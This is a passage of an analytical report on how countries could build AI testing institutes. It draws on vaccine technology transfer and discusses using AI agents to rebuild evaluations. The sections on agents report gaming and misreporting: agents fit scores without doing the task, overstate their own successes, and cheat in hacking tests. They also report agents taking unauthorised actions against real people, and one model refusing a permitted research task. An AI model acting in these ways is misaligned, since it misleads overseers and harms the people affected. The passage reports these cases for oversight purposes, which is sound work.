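Progress was much slower after that. Methods that purify a small amount of mRNA may not work on a large scale, and the established companies keep their methods secret. In March 2022, Afrigen signed an agreement with the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Scientists at the institute's Vaccine Research Center shared what they knew and trained Afrigen's staff there in person.

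In May 2026, South Africa's regulator certified Afrigen to make material for early clinical trials, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *‘Failure was Never an Option’*. That was 59 months after WHO chose the company, and making its first candidate had taken only about a tenth of that time. Certification for early trials is still well short of permission to sell a vaccine.

The delay had other causes besides missing know-how. Afrigen had to build up a certified facility, money was short, and the work became less urgent once other companies were making more COVID-19 vaccine than the world needed. But Friede said at the time that the wait for approval could be shorter only if the established companies shared their technology and data. In 2023, Panagopoulos and Sideri expected approval in 2024, but the vaccine was never approved because the programme stopped its clinical development.

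### Where the 15 partners stand

The programme has 15 manufacturing partners, each in a different country. The first was Biovac, which is working out how to make the vaccine on a larger scale. WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme* reports that the first transfer, from Afrigen to Biovac, was completed in September 2024. That was more than three years after the programme's launch, even though both companies are in Cape Town.

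In November 2024, the Medicines Patent Pool (2024) expected every partner to have demonstrated the technology at its own site by December 2026. The Medicines Patent Pool reported that by October 2026 Afrigen had given 13 partners three weeks of intensive training, but only four demonstrations were complete. The organisation planned three more by the end of the year and another six by the middle of 2027. It warns that a partner that has completed a demonstration may not have finished setting up production. Biovac expected to finish its scale-up work in December 2026.

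The partners are therefore at least six months behind schedule, and no mRNA vaccine from the programme is yet on sale. But most of them have now had hands-on training in a technology they couldn't have learned anywhere else in 2021, and they can use it against other diseases. The programme's researchers are working on vaccines for tuberculosis, HIV and pandemic influenza, among others. The Medicines Patent Pool's *mRNA Technology Transfer Programme*, a brochure from October 2025, sets a goal of up to 11 certified factories in ten countries by 2030.

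It is still uncertain whether anyone will buy what those factories make. Dutt, Mazzucato and Torreele found in *An mRNA technology transfer programme and economic sustainability in health care* (2024) that donors had committed $128.9 million by May 2023, about three-quarters of it for the South African organisations. They doubted that all the partners could raise the rest of the money they needed, because neither governments nor international bodies had promised to buy the vaccines. The Medicines Patent Pool now says that transfer alone is "not sufficient" and that new factories could be underused.

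Biovac seems to have learned this lesson. It is building a large plant, due to be ready by 2028, that will first make a cholera vaccine, then vaccines for polio, pneumonia and meningitis (Burger, 2026, *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine production facility*). These are conventional vaccines that governments and international agencies already buy.

People still learn vaccine technology transfer partly in person. ICGEB's *Training for African vaccine manufacturing* (2026) reports that in November 2026, staff from African vaccine manufacturers completed a technology transfer course that combined remote teaching with time at a centre in Trieste, Italy.

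### Who should do the teaching?

Herder and Benavides interviewed 35 people and concluded that WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool kept too much control. The money was held in Geneva, and two committees that the organisations had set up decided how to spend it. Brazil's state-owned manufacturer, Bio-Manguinhos, had applied to be a regional hub and believed that WHO had accepted it. On a visit to Cape Town in April 2022, its staff learned that it would be one of the recipients instead.

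The most relevant criticism here is that the Medicines Patent Pool, rather than Afrigen, handled most of the transfer. Afrigen gave most partners a three-day course, but the Medicines Patent Pool hired a team of five, visited the partners' factories, and passed on Afrigen's information. Partners had contracts with the Pool and not with Afrigen, so one of them described everything as going from Afrigen to the Pool in Geneva and then to the recipients. A participant with more than 30 years in the industry said that the people who teach a process need to be in the factory that uses it.

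Collins would probably have agreed, since nobody he heard of had learned to build the laser from a teacher who had never built one.

WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool replied in Health Policy Watch's *Update on the mRNA Technology Transfer Programme* (2024). They said the Medicines Patent Pool answered the partners' many questions about buildings, equipment and processes so that Afrigen and Biovac could concentrate on developing the technology. Herder and Benavides had written that governments of low- and middle-income countries had no direct representation, but WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool said the South African government and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention had sat on one of the two committees from the start.

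The reply answers part of the criticism. Afrigen was still inventing the process, and questions from 15 companies could have halted its work, as enquiries about the TEA laser did for one of its inventors. If the committee's membership was as the organisations describe, Herder and Benavides were wrong about this, although neither member could speak for the nine partners outside Africa. But an office that answers questions about floor plans can't replace a colleague who has made the vaccine. The programme seems to have accepted this, since Afrigen's own staff later gave the three-week training.

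An AI testing hub would face the same choice. Its coordinators could reasonably collect questions, organise courses and keep documents up to date, but they would teach elicitation and red teaming poorly unless they also tested models themselves.

### How far does the comparison go?

The most obvious difference between AI tests and vaccines is that code can be copied exactly, while every vaccine factory is slightly different. Pfizer had to close its own plant in Belgium for four weeks to refit it for the COVID-19 vaccine, and checking that a single site works properly can take up to a year. Rerunning a published test is therefore much easier than the record of vaccine transfers suggests.

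The vaccine comparison may make the harder parts of AI testing look easier to transfer than they are, because vaccine production changes slowly. Most influenza vaccine is still made in eggs, as it has been for decades. Regulation also slows change, since even a small alteration to a production line can trigger a new review. A company that takes five years to learn the process can therefore expect to use it for many more. If an AI institute took 5.3 years to master a set of hacking tests, the tests would be too easy for new models long before it finished.

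In this respect, the mRNA programme is a better guide for AI institutes than the influenza programme. Its COVID-19 vaccine was out of date before anyone could sell it, but the method was still useful for other diseases. An AI institute should expect its first tests to become obsolete, and judge a transfer by whether its staff can build the next ones. It would also need to stay in touch with the people who trained its staff, because what they know will change too.

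Chadwick and colleagues could count 13 approved vaccines because a regulator had examined the evidence for each one and approved it. Nobody certifies an AI institute's tests, so successful transfers can't be counted in the same way. Proficiency tests with reference models could partly substitute for a regulator, but somebody would have to run them and governments would have to care about the results.

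Approval also takes time. One influenza manufacturer waited longer because its national regulator had never assessed that kind of vaccine. An AI institute needs no licence to run its first test, which makes it much easier to start testing, even before it can do so well.

An institute needs a government that keeps asking for its work, even though it doesn't sell anything. Many governments that wanted influenza factories after the 2009 pandemic later lost interest. The same could happen to an institute that a government announces around a summit, and its staff would have little chance to practise between bursts of attention. This is only an analogy, and no institute has existed long enough to show whether it holds.

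The refusal of the established vaccine companies has a closer parallel in AI testing. Afrigen managed without them because it could read about Moderna's vaccine, buy the ingredients and make its own. An institute can do much the same with an open model. It can't rebuild a closed model from public information, so it needs the developer's permission to test a version without safeguards or to examine the model's internals. If the developer refuses, the institute can test only what ordinary customers can use, however skilled its staff are.

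## Can AI agents supply the missing skill?

Afrigen's scientists could make a vaccine from public information because they knew enough to fill in what it left out. A new AI institute may have nobody who can do that for a difficult test. But its staff could give the paper describing the test to an AI agent and tell it to rebuild the test, run it and fix whatever breaks. If agents are good enough at this, a shortage of engineers matters much less than the history of lasers and vaccines suggests.

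### From rerunning code to rebuilding it

Agents can already rerun most published code. In a benchmark called CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code behind a paper and must reproduce the published results. The organisers' leaderboard pages, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*, show that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the organisers' scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's. Aigazine reports that the score rose to 95% after people corrected the automatic grading. The organisers then announced that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Although they were experienced evaluators, an outsider had to show them how much their set-up had underrated the model.

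Rebuilding a method without the authors' code is harder. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) tested agents on this task with 20 machine learning papers, and the best agent scored 21.0%. According to Scale AI, people with PhDs in the field scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours. LLM Stats now lists a *PaperBench* score of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It lists no other model's score, so the best agents may do better.

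More recent benchmarks show how much it helps agents to have the files released with a paper. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 machine learning papers from 2025, along with any released files. The best agent reproduced the chosen result for 41% of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model. That fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when there was no code. The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these figures probably understate what leading agents can do.

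In a December 2026 test called FrontierCS 2, researchers at Berkeley deleted the most important code from 48 computer science projects and asked AI agents to write a better replacement. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28 of them (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). But it had the rest of each project to build on, and an institute with only a paper would not.

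Britain's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI agents can rebuild biology tools from published papers, because a company gains little by keeping a dangerous tool private if they can. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gave agents training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either a paper's abstract or its full text. Claude Opus 5's versions of ProteinMPNN, a tool that designs protein sequences to fit a given shape, averaged 109.5% of the original's score with the full paper and 101.0% with the abstract alone. They weren't necessarily better tools, because the agent had concentrated on the one measure being scored. An attempt cost about $19.

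### Results that only look right

Another of the tools, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions scored about as well as the original but generated almost no new structures, because the agent had built a table of known proteins and returned entries from it. Claude Opus 5's two best attempts scored 58% and 60%, but almost none of their structures contained a beta sheet, a common folding pattern found in 98 of the original tool's 100 structures. Someone who knows proteins would find that suspicious, but the scores alone don't show it.

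Agents have the same weakness in other sciences. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tests whether they can redo key experiments from published papers in specialist scientific software. GPT-6 Astra did best, fully reproducing 13 of the 93 tasks, according to *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！* (Huang 黄, 2026). On average, the agents got over 60% of the marks for setting up the experiments and over 60% for running them, but only about 43% for showing that the results supported the paper's conclusion. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to simulate a phone with eight antennas. It wrote an important dimension into the settings file but never applied it to the simulated antenna. The simulation still ran normally, and some of the results passed.

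An agent's own report is a poor guide to whether it succeeded. In RECLAIM, one agent claimed 43 successes, but the auditor, another AI model, confirmed only 10 of its runs. The strongest agent claimed only 19 successes, but the auditor confirmed 27. The most common error was writing out a whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In successful runs that had to rebuild a method, the agents usually made such a check before using much computing time. An institute could instruct its agents to check early too.

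### Tools that write and run safety tests

Some tools already automate much of the testing. Anthropic released *Petri* in October 2025. The tester describes a situation to explore, and an AI agent plays the part of users and tools in a long conversation with the model under test. Petri then summarises what the model did and flags worrying behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 ready-made scenarios, as well as measures meant to make models less likely to notice that they are being tested.

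With Bloom, the researcher describes a behaviour, such as flattery, instead of a situation, and the tool generates many scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, report that its scores agreed closely with their own marking, and that it reliably distinguished ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones. The second test is useful because the correct answer was known in advance, though planted behaviours may differ from those that arise naturally.

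With either tool, a small team could produce in an afternoon a set of tests that would once have taken weeks. This would make it easier to replace tests that go out of date. But neither tool can determine which behaviour a government should worry about, and if a judge model misreads Kiswahili, generating more scenarios will not correct its errors.

National institutes use agents too. The AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, it also described using leading models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform. According to NIST, the American centre had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a system of AI reviewers to search them for cheating. These are two of the most experienced institutes, and they used agents to do more of what their staff could already do. No national institute seems to have reported using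 an agent to supply a skill it lacked.

### Which gaps can an agent close?

Of Collins's five kinds of tacit knowledge, agents should help most with mismatched salience, where the expert doesn't think to mention a detail and the learner doesn't think to ask. If a paper leaves out how its parser treats "$42.00", an agent can try several parsers in a few minutes and see which one reproduces the published score. It can also do much of the routine work of elicitation, such as trying 50 prompts and recording the results. The laser builders couldn't test variations this easily, because each new arrangement of the capacitor took considerable work.

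Knowledge that experts have withheld is harder for agents to supply, but they can sometimes reinvent it. ReproBAIT includes a molecule-design tool whose developer has never released the code. All four agents built versions that scored within about 2% of the original on average. However, the task turned out to be easy, and the score measured only whether the molecules were valid.

Agents can uncover unrecognised knowledge by changing one setting at a time, as one of the laboratories in the cancer drug study did, but they also create more of it. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Malik, 2026) found that agents often listed the wrong supporting software for programs they had just written, even when the programs worked. For identical tasks, the lists from different agents overlapped by as little as 7%, and newer agents were no better. A test written this way could run at one institute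 and fail at another. The first institute can prevent this by installing the test on an empty machine before sharing it.

Agents can supply some of the ostensive knowledge, such as what a transcript looks like when a broken tool is hurting a model's performance. An agent can read every transcript and flag the odd ones, but someone still has to decide which flags matter. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a model rerun the files behind 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them. At ten minutes per article, a person would need about 577 hours to review the flagged ones.

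Similarly, when OpenAI and its academic partners used agents to modernise scientific software, much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. An institute with agents will therefore need fewer programmers, but it may need just as many people who can tell when a result is wrong.

### Does an agent need to live in a society?

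Collins thinks machines face a barrier with the remaining kind of knowledge, which people have but can't explain. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he contrasts balancing on a bicycle, which a machine could learn, with riding one in traffic. A cyclist in traffic has to know who gives way to whom and what a driver's glance means. These habits vary from place to place and keep changing, and people learn them by living among others who have them. Collins argues that nobody knows how to build a machine that can take part in a society in this way.

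The best reply is that a society leaves an enormous written record of its habits, and language models learn from it. Claude Opus 5 matched ProteinMPNN's score from an abstract, which could have contained only a fraction of the choices involved, so the agent must have relied on what it had learned about how researchers in the field normally work. It may also have memorised some of the original code, which is public. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that agents had memorised parts of the public tools. But memorised code can't explain the results for the tool whose code is secret.

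Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built an agent around Collins's later division of tacit knowledge into three kinds. The agent looks for relational knowledge in the code of papers that the target paper cites, and uses the trial and error of debugging as a substitute for bodily skill. For collective knowledge, it searches groups of similar projects for shared habits. On 40 papers, the agent's reproductions came within about 10% of the official results on average.

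Collins could fairly answer that a habit anyone can extract from published code was always relational knowledge that nobody had gathered, not collective knowledge in his sense. He would keep his theory, but he would also concede that a machine can acquire much of what looks like the unwritten culture of a technical field. Most of the habits involved in running a test are relational knowledge of this kind.

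His argument is stronger where little has been written down or the answer is still changing. A phrase may have become a threat in one Kenyan town last month, and no model will have been trained on text about it. Choosing which risk to test first also depends on what a government is willing to tolerate, and on intelligence that it won't put into a commercial chatbot. Although an agent can draw up a long list of risks, a parliament can't hold it accountable for picking the wrong one. Whether other institutes trust a result will also depend on the people who put their names to it.

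Failures that look like missing tacit knowledge can instead come from bad advice. In a 2025 study, novices got little benefit from language models when they attempted difficult laboratory work, a result that could easily be blamed on their lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave better advice. Better models may also remove some of the barrier that people now attribute to craft.

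### Relying on the companies under test

The best agents come from the companies whose models an institute is supposed to test. A company could change its agent without notice, withdraw it, or learn from the institute's requests what the next test will contain. Its safeguards can also block the work. Muthupandiyan and colleagues wanted to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused to do the task.

An open model avoids most of these problems, because an institute can keep a copy on its own computers, but the results are somewhat worse. On ProteinMPNN, the open model Kimi K3 averaged 92.0% with the full paper, compared with 109.5% for Claude Opus 5. In PaperBenchX, Kimi K3 fully reproduced 7 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra reproduced 13. The gap may narrow for this kind of work. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model that replicated papers better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.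 That model uses other coding agents as tools, however, so an institute would have to check where those came from.

Anthropic says it has handed Petri to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that people will see its results as neutral. This changes who controls the code, but the tool still needs one model to ask the questions and another to judge the answers. An institute should take both from a developer other than the one whose model it is testing.

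Two AI agents may miss the same faults, perhaps because their models learned from much of the same text. Suppose each agent misses 20% of the faults in a set of tests. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of the faults (0.2 × 0.2). If the second agent misses half of the faults that the first missed, both will miss 10%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the figure stays at 20% and the second agent adds nothing. An institute can measure this overlap by planting 50 faults and counting how many of the first agent's misses the second catches. It should also give the same tests to a person, who may catch different faults.

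Having separate teams repeat the same work also helps, because conflicting results can reveal problems that a single team would have no sign of. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers from a machine learning conference. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the 2,226 papers.

Agents can also misbehave. The AI Security Institute found agents cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, and during one routine test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Those agents were being tested, but an agent that builds tests needs many of the same freedoms. A new institute therefore needs a secure place to run agents before it can use them to make up for missing skills, and someone other than the agent has to check that the place is secure.

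### Staff who have never done it by hand

An institute that begins with agents may never train people who could do the work without them. Its staff might run hundreds of tests without learning to recognize a broken one. There is no good evidence yet on how often this happens, but such staff could miss a failure like GPT-5.6 Sol's table of proteins, where the tool ran and the score was excellent even though the agent hadn't done the task.

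Before they use an agent, new staff could rebuild one or two simple tests by hand and read the failed attempts themselves. This would take weeks. After that, a colleague could regularly slip errors into agents' finished work and record how many the staff catch. If they catch just three out of ten, the institute shouldn't publish results that only an agent has checked.

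## What do new institutes have, and what do they lack?

People have to check an AI agent's work, and some institutes have far more staff to do it than others. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute, without saying how many years the money would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's annual funding by about 60%.

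The American body gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still has no permanent head. The government fired one director within days in April, the replacement resigned in July, and other staff have also left. In June, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

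Figures for the other institutes are less complete. Most are amounts that governments promised in launch announcements, and current spending may differ.

| Country | Kind of body | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Research organisation inside a government department | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year, plus the new £120 million |
| US | Part of the standards agency NIST | $10 million a year |
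| Canada | Government institute that also funds outside research | C$50 million over five years (announced 2024) |
| Australia | Part of the industry department | A$29.9 million (announced 2025) |
| Singapore | Centre at a university | S$50 million for the whole centre, which also does other research (announced 2022) |
| South Korea | Part of a state electronics research institute | About 30 staff planned (2024) |
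| Japan | Part of a government IT agency | No comparable figure |
| France | Partnership of existing public bodies | No comparable figure |
| India | Hub linked to universities and other research bodies | No comparable figure |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute when it joined the Network | No comparable figure |

The institutes in Japan, France, India and Kenya don't seem to publish how many of their staff test models. Budgets are a poor guide to ability. Singapore's institute has far less money than Britain's, but it ran more of the Network's language and agent tests than any other member.

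Some tests cost much more to run than others. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, the 1,319 questions in GSM8K would cost about $13 if each used 2,000 tokens. At that price, testing one model on the British institute's hacking tasks could use nearly 18 billion tokens and cost about $89,000, which is nearly 1% of the American centre's annual budget.

### Legal powers

The British institute still can't force a developer to hand over a model. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law, which they saw as a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. A year later, a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would get binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The AI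 minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

South Korea's AI law provides a legal basis for the country's institute, but that does not by itself give the institute a right to demand access to models. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission that right for general-purpose models and lets it fine developers that refuse.

Legal power is of little use without people who can exercise it. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, gives the example of Britain's early laws protecting children in mills, which achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833 but gave it only four inspectors for thousands of mills. A country that gained the right to inspect every new AI model could also have too few people able to do it.

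### How Britain got its experts

Britain's AI Security Institute hired many of its experts from organisations that already had the skill. Jade Leung, its first chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. She is now the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Other technical staff came from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories, and an interim director came from GCHQ, the intelligence agency.

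These people still had to work out a great deal for themselves. But Britain's experience mainly shows that a government can quickly recruit good testers who already live nearby or are willing to move. It is much weaker evidence that a government can train them. London is also home to Google DeepMind, and most capitals have no comparable AI company.

Recruiting from AI companies has drawbacks. A former employee may still own shares in a company whose model the institute is testing, or may be too ready to believe old colleagues. But someone who has worked inside a developer knows what kinds of internal results exist and whom to ask for them. An institute can require staff to sell their shares. Friendships are harder to deal with, and they are probably also part of why companies talk to the institute so freely.

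A country without this labour market could hire people with related skills and teach them about models. A network security tester already knows what a successful break-in looks like, and someone who runs quality checks in a hospital laboratory knows how a plausible result can be wrong. The country could also offer remote jobs to its citizens abroad, although it might not want them to handle secret material outside the country.

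Australia used people from five outside groups for the Network's 2025 tests of AI agents, as it had for the language exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A country can do this only if it has such groups and they have time to spare.

Keeping testers may be as hard as finding them. Suppose an institute has ten testers who stay for two years on average, and each new tester needs six months of training. The institute will have to replace five testers a year, so two or three of the ten will be in training at any time. If the average stay fell to one year, half the team would be in training.

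### How skill passes from one team to another

In a secondment, one institute lends an employee to another for a few months. Britain has agreed to exchange staff with the United States and Australia. Secondments are a good way to pass on the kind of knowledge Collins described, because the visitor can see details that nobody would think to mention. None of the three governments seems to have published what anyone learned from the exchanges.

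New institutes can learn even more from joint tests before a model's release. Ilott and Leung mention several joint exercises with the American institute in their first year. A newcomer who took part would see which strange results experienced testers investigate and which they ignore when they have only a few days left. But the developer has to agree to let the newcomer in, so the institutes with the least experience are also the least likely to take part.

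Courses can reach people before an institute hires them, as can fellowships such as MATS, where Nanda chooses his students. ARENA, a course in London, teaches programmers interpretability and evaluation in person over about a month, and also publishes its exercises online. A useful study would compare people who attended with people who did the exercises alone. If the second group later tested models as well as the first, governments could save a lot of money on travel. The study would have to account for ARENA also choosing its students.

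Outside contractors can supply a finished test. In February 2025 the American centre formed a research partnership with the company Scale AI, and their first test, DualChem, came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have harmless or harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The government chose chemistry, and Scale's research lead worked alongside the centre's staff.

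Scale tried the test on about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The best model got about two-thirds right. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. The centre now has a test that it might have struggled to build on $10 million a year, but it is less clear whether its own staff could build the next one. A government that wants to learn from a contractor could require the company to hand over the questions it rejected and its reasons, then have government staff write the next 100 questions for the company to review.

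### What teaching costs the teacher

One of the laser's inventors lost a year of his own work to requests for help, and the British institute has more potential pupils than he did. If it lent two testers to each of ten countries for six months a year, it would lose ten person-years of work annually, or up to a tenth of its technical staff's time. The real loss would probably be greater, because the recipients would ask for its best people.

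Weekly calls would take less staff time than secondments. An hour-long call with each of ten teams, plus two hours of preparation for each, would take 30 hours a week, a little less than one full-time job. Hosting ten visitors who each need a day of somebody's time every week would take two full-time jobs. Nanda's experience with weekly meetings suggests starting with calls and saving secondments for problems that a call can't solve, such as setting up a secure laboratory.

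Nobody seems to have measured which of these methods works best, although it wouldn't be hard to begin. Suppose 20 people apply for a course with ten places. The organisers could draw lots to decide which ten to teach now and which ten to teach in six months. Just before the second group starts, they could give everybody a reference model with a planted flaw. If eight of the trained people and three of the others found it, luck alone would produce such a large advantage less than 4% of the time. This would show that the course helps people find that sort of flaw, but not whether they could design a test for a new risk, which would take longer to check.

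### When the missing thing is the model

An institute with excellent staff can still fail to test a new model because the developer won't share it. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from British testers until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites an American official who said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they’re American companies".

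In October the White House dropped the request, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute had much the same people and software before, during and after the dispute. A decision in another country had cut off what it most needed, and training could not have restored it.

Planting a flaw in an open model can help show whether an institute lacks testing capacity or access to models. If the institute downloads the model and misses the flaw, it needs better testers or more time. If it tests open models well but gets access to new closed ones only when the public does, it needs an agreement with the developer, and paying for more staff training would not help.

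In the long run, though, a lack of access can limit testers' skills, because those who never see an unreleased model get no practice at working to a release date or questioning a company's engineers. They also can't learn by comparing their results with the developer's. A new institute might therefore ask to observe a British or American test before it asks for access to a model. Developers reasonably object to sharing early models widely, since every extra tester takes up engineers' time and creates another way for secrets to leak.

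### Test material that stays private

New institutes can't see many of the best tests, because the owners withhold dangerous material and answers that models could learn. Ilott and Leung say that the British institute also withholds some of its results. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has decided not to release its framework for evaluating the most capable models.

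Scale has held back DualChem's data mainly to stop models from learning the answers, according to FedScoop. A test that is secret only for this reason is easier to share. The owner of a 600-question test of this kind could give new institutes 100 questions as teaching material and lose almost no precision. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error of its score would rise from about 2.0 to 2.2 percentage points.

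Dangerous material needs more care, because even one leaked answer could matter. The owner could share it only with staff who have passed a security check, which would let them learn from it. Or the owner could run the test for the other institute and send back the score. That is safer, but the institute learns only the score and will have to ask again if its next problem needs a slightly different test.

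A new institute can learn the general method from a harmless substitute. For example, the owner of a secret test on making nerve gas could publish one on a harmless chemical that is difficult to make, with the same marking scheme and examples of good and bad answers. The new institute's own chemists could then write the dangerous version in private. This would duplicate some work, but fewer copies of the secret questions would exist.

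### A government that will use the results

The remaining shortage is political. In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), sent in late November, the British institute's directors warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute was highly uncertain. Burnham quoted this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and wants an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027.

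Few institutes have such an attentive audience. It is still too early to say the government has acted on the warning, because a speech and a few phone calls don't make any model safer. The extra £120 million is stronger evidence that ministers value the institute, but it pays for more findings without committing anyone to respond to them.

The American centre has had a harder time. ABC News reports that the centre stopped publishing its research, that Congress began asking why in August, and that officials later asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders couldn't judge the testers' skill from either outcome.

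A small country can decide which models its own hospitals and benefits offices use, even though it can't expect to delay a model's release in California. A new institute would do well to start by advising on those decisions. If a Kenyan institute found that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili, the health ministry could refuse to buy it that same week. Officials would also learn what the institute is for, and might be more willing to listen when it reports a more alarming finding.

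### Should every country be able to do everything?

The September dispute is the best argument for full testing ability in every country. Governments that rely on another country's institute can lose its help for reasons unrelated to them. They may also need to test whether a model could attack a particular power station, but be unwilling to tell even an ally where the station is vulnerable. Separate institutes can also check one another, as the Network's first mathematics test showed.

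But a national institute wouldn't have protected Britain from the dispute, because Britain already had one. Full independence would require access to models as well as people. There may also be too few people. If ten countries each built an institute like Britain's, they would need over 1,000 technical staff and would have to hire many of them from the same few companies.

The institutes would need far fewer teams if they specialised. Suppose the Network divided testing into ten areas, such as hacking, biology and agents that handle money. Ten countries that each covered every area would need 100 teams. If each area had two teams in different countries, 20 would be enough, or two per country, and each team could study its subject in more depth. The institutes already specialise to some extent. Britain has led much of the work on hacking, while Singapore has concentrated on languages and data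 leaks.

Each area needs a second team because a single specialist could lose its funding or make a mistake that nobody else could recognise. The American centre's silence this year shows how quickly others could stop hearing about a specialist's work. Members would also have to trust one another to share bad news, and a country whose own company had built a dangerous model might be slow to do so.

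A shared hub would be the most efficient way to teach. It could run courses for several countries at once, maintain the reference models and lend out specialists, as the vaccine programmes did. It would also reduce the number of places that hold secret tests. If each copy of a dataset had a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with copies at ten institutes and 2% with a single copy at the hub. The hub's real risk would probably be higher than 2%, however, because it would be a more attractive target.

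Britain is the obvious host for a hub because it has the staff and has offered to help. But a hub in London would have lost access to the new American models in September, along with everyone else there. Members could reduce this risk by giving the hub its own agreements with developers, although the White House might have objected to those too. The hub's teachers would also have to keep testing models themselves.

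Governments could avoid building much of this by relying on independent evaluators. METR and Apollo Research already have experienced staff, and several governments could share the cost of one good test. Scale says it could repeat the DualChem approach in any subject the government cares about. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan told Parliament in May 2026 that Britain has made a wider industry of private AI testers part of its official approach.

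Testers depend on whoever pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies either test their own models or choose who does, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. A developer may also own part of a tester, as when Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. In 2024 the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify that a system was safe. An accrediting body could start more modestly by checking whether evaluators can find flaws it has planted.

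Even Scale's head of policy says that the government has to analyse the results and make the decisions. So a country that buys all its tests still needs a few people who can read the transcripts, rerun some of the tests and tell a minister when a contractor's result looks wrong. With perhaps five or ten such people, a new institute could specialise in one area, such as harms in its own languages, and use a hub or contractors for the rest. That seems a better use of a small budget than copying Britain, provided a second institute can check the new institute's work.
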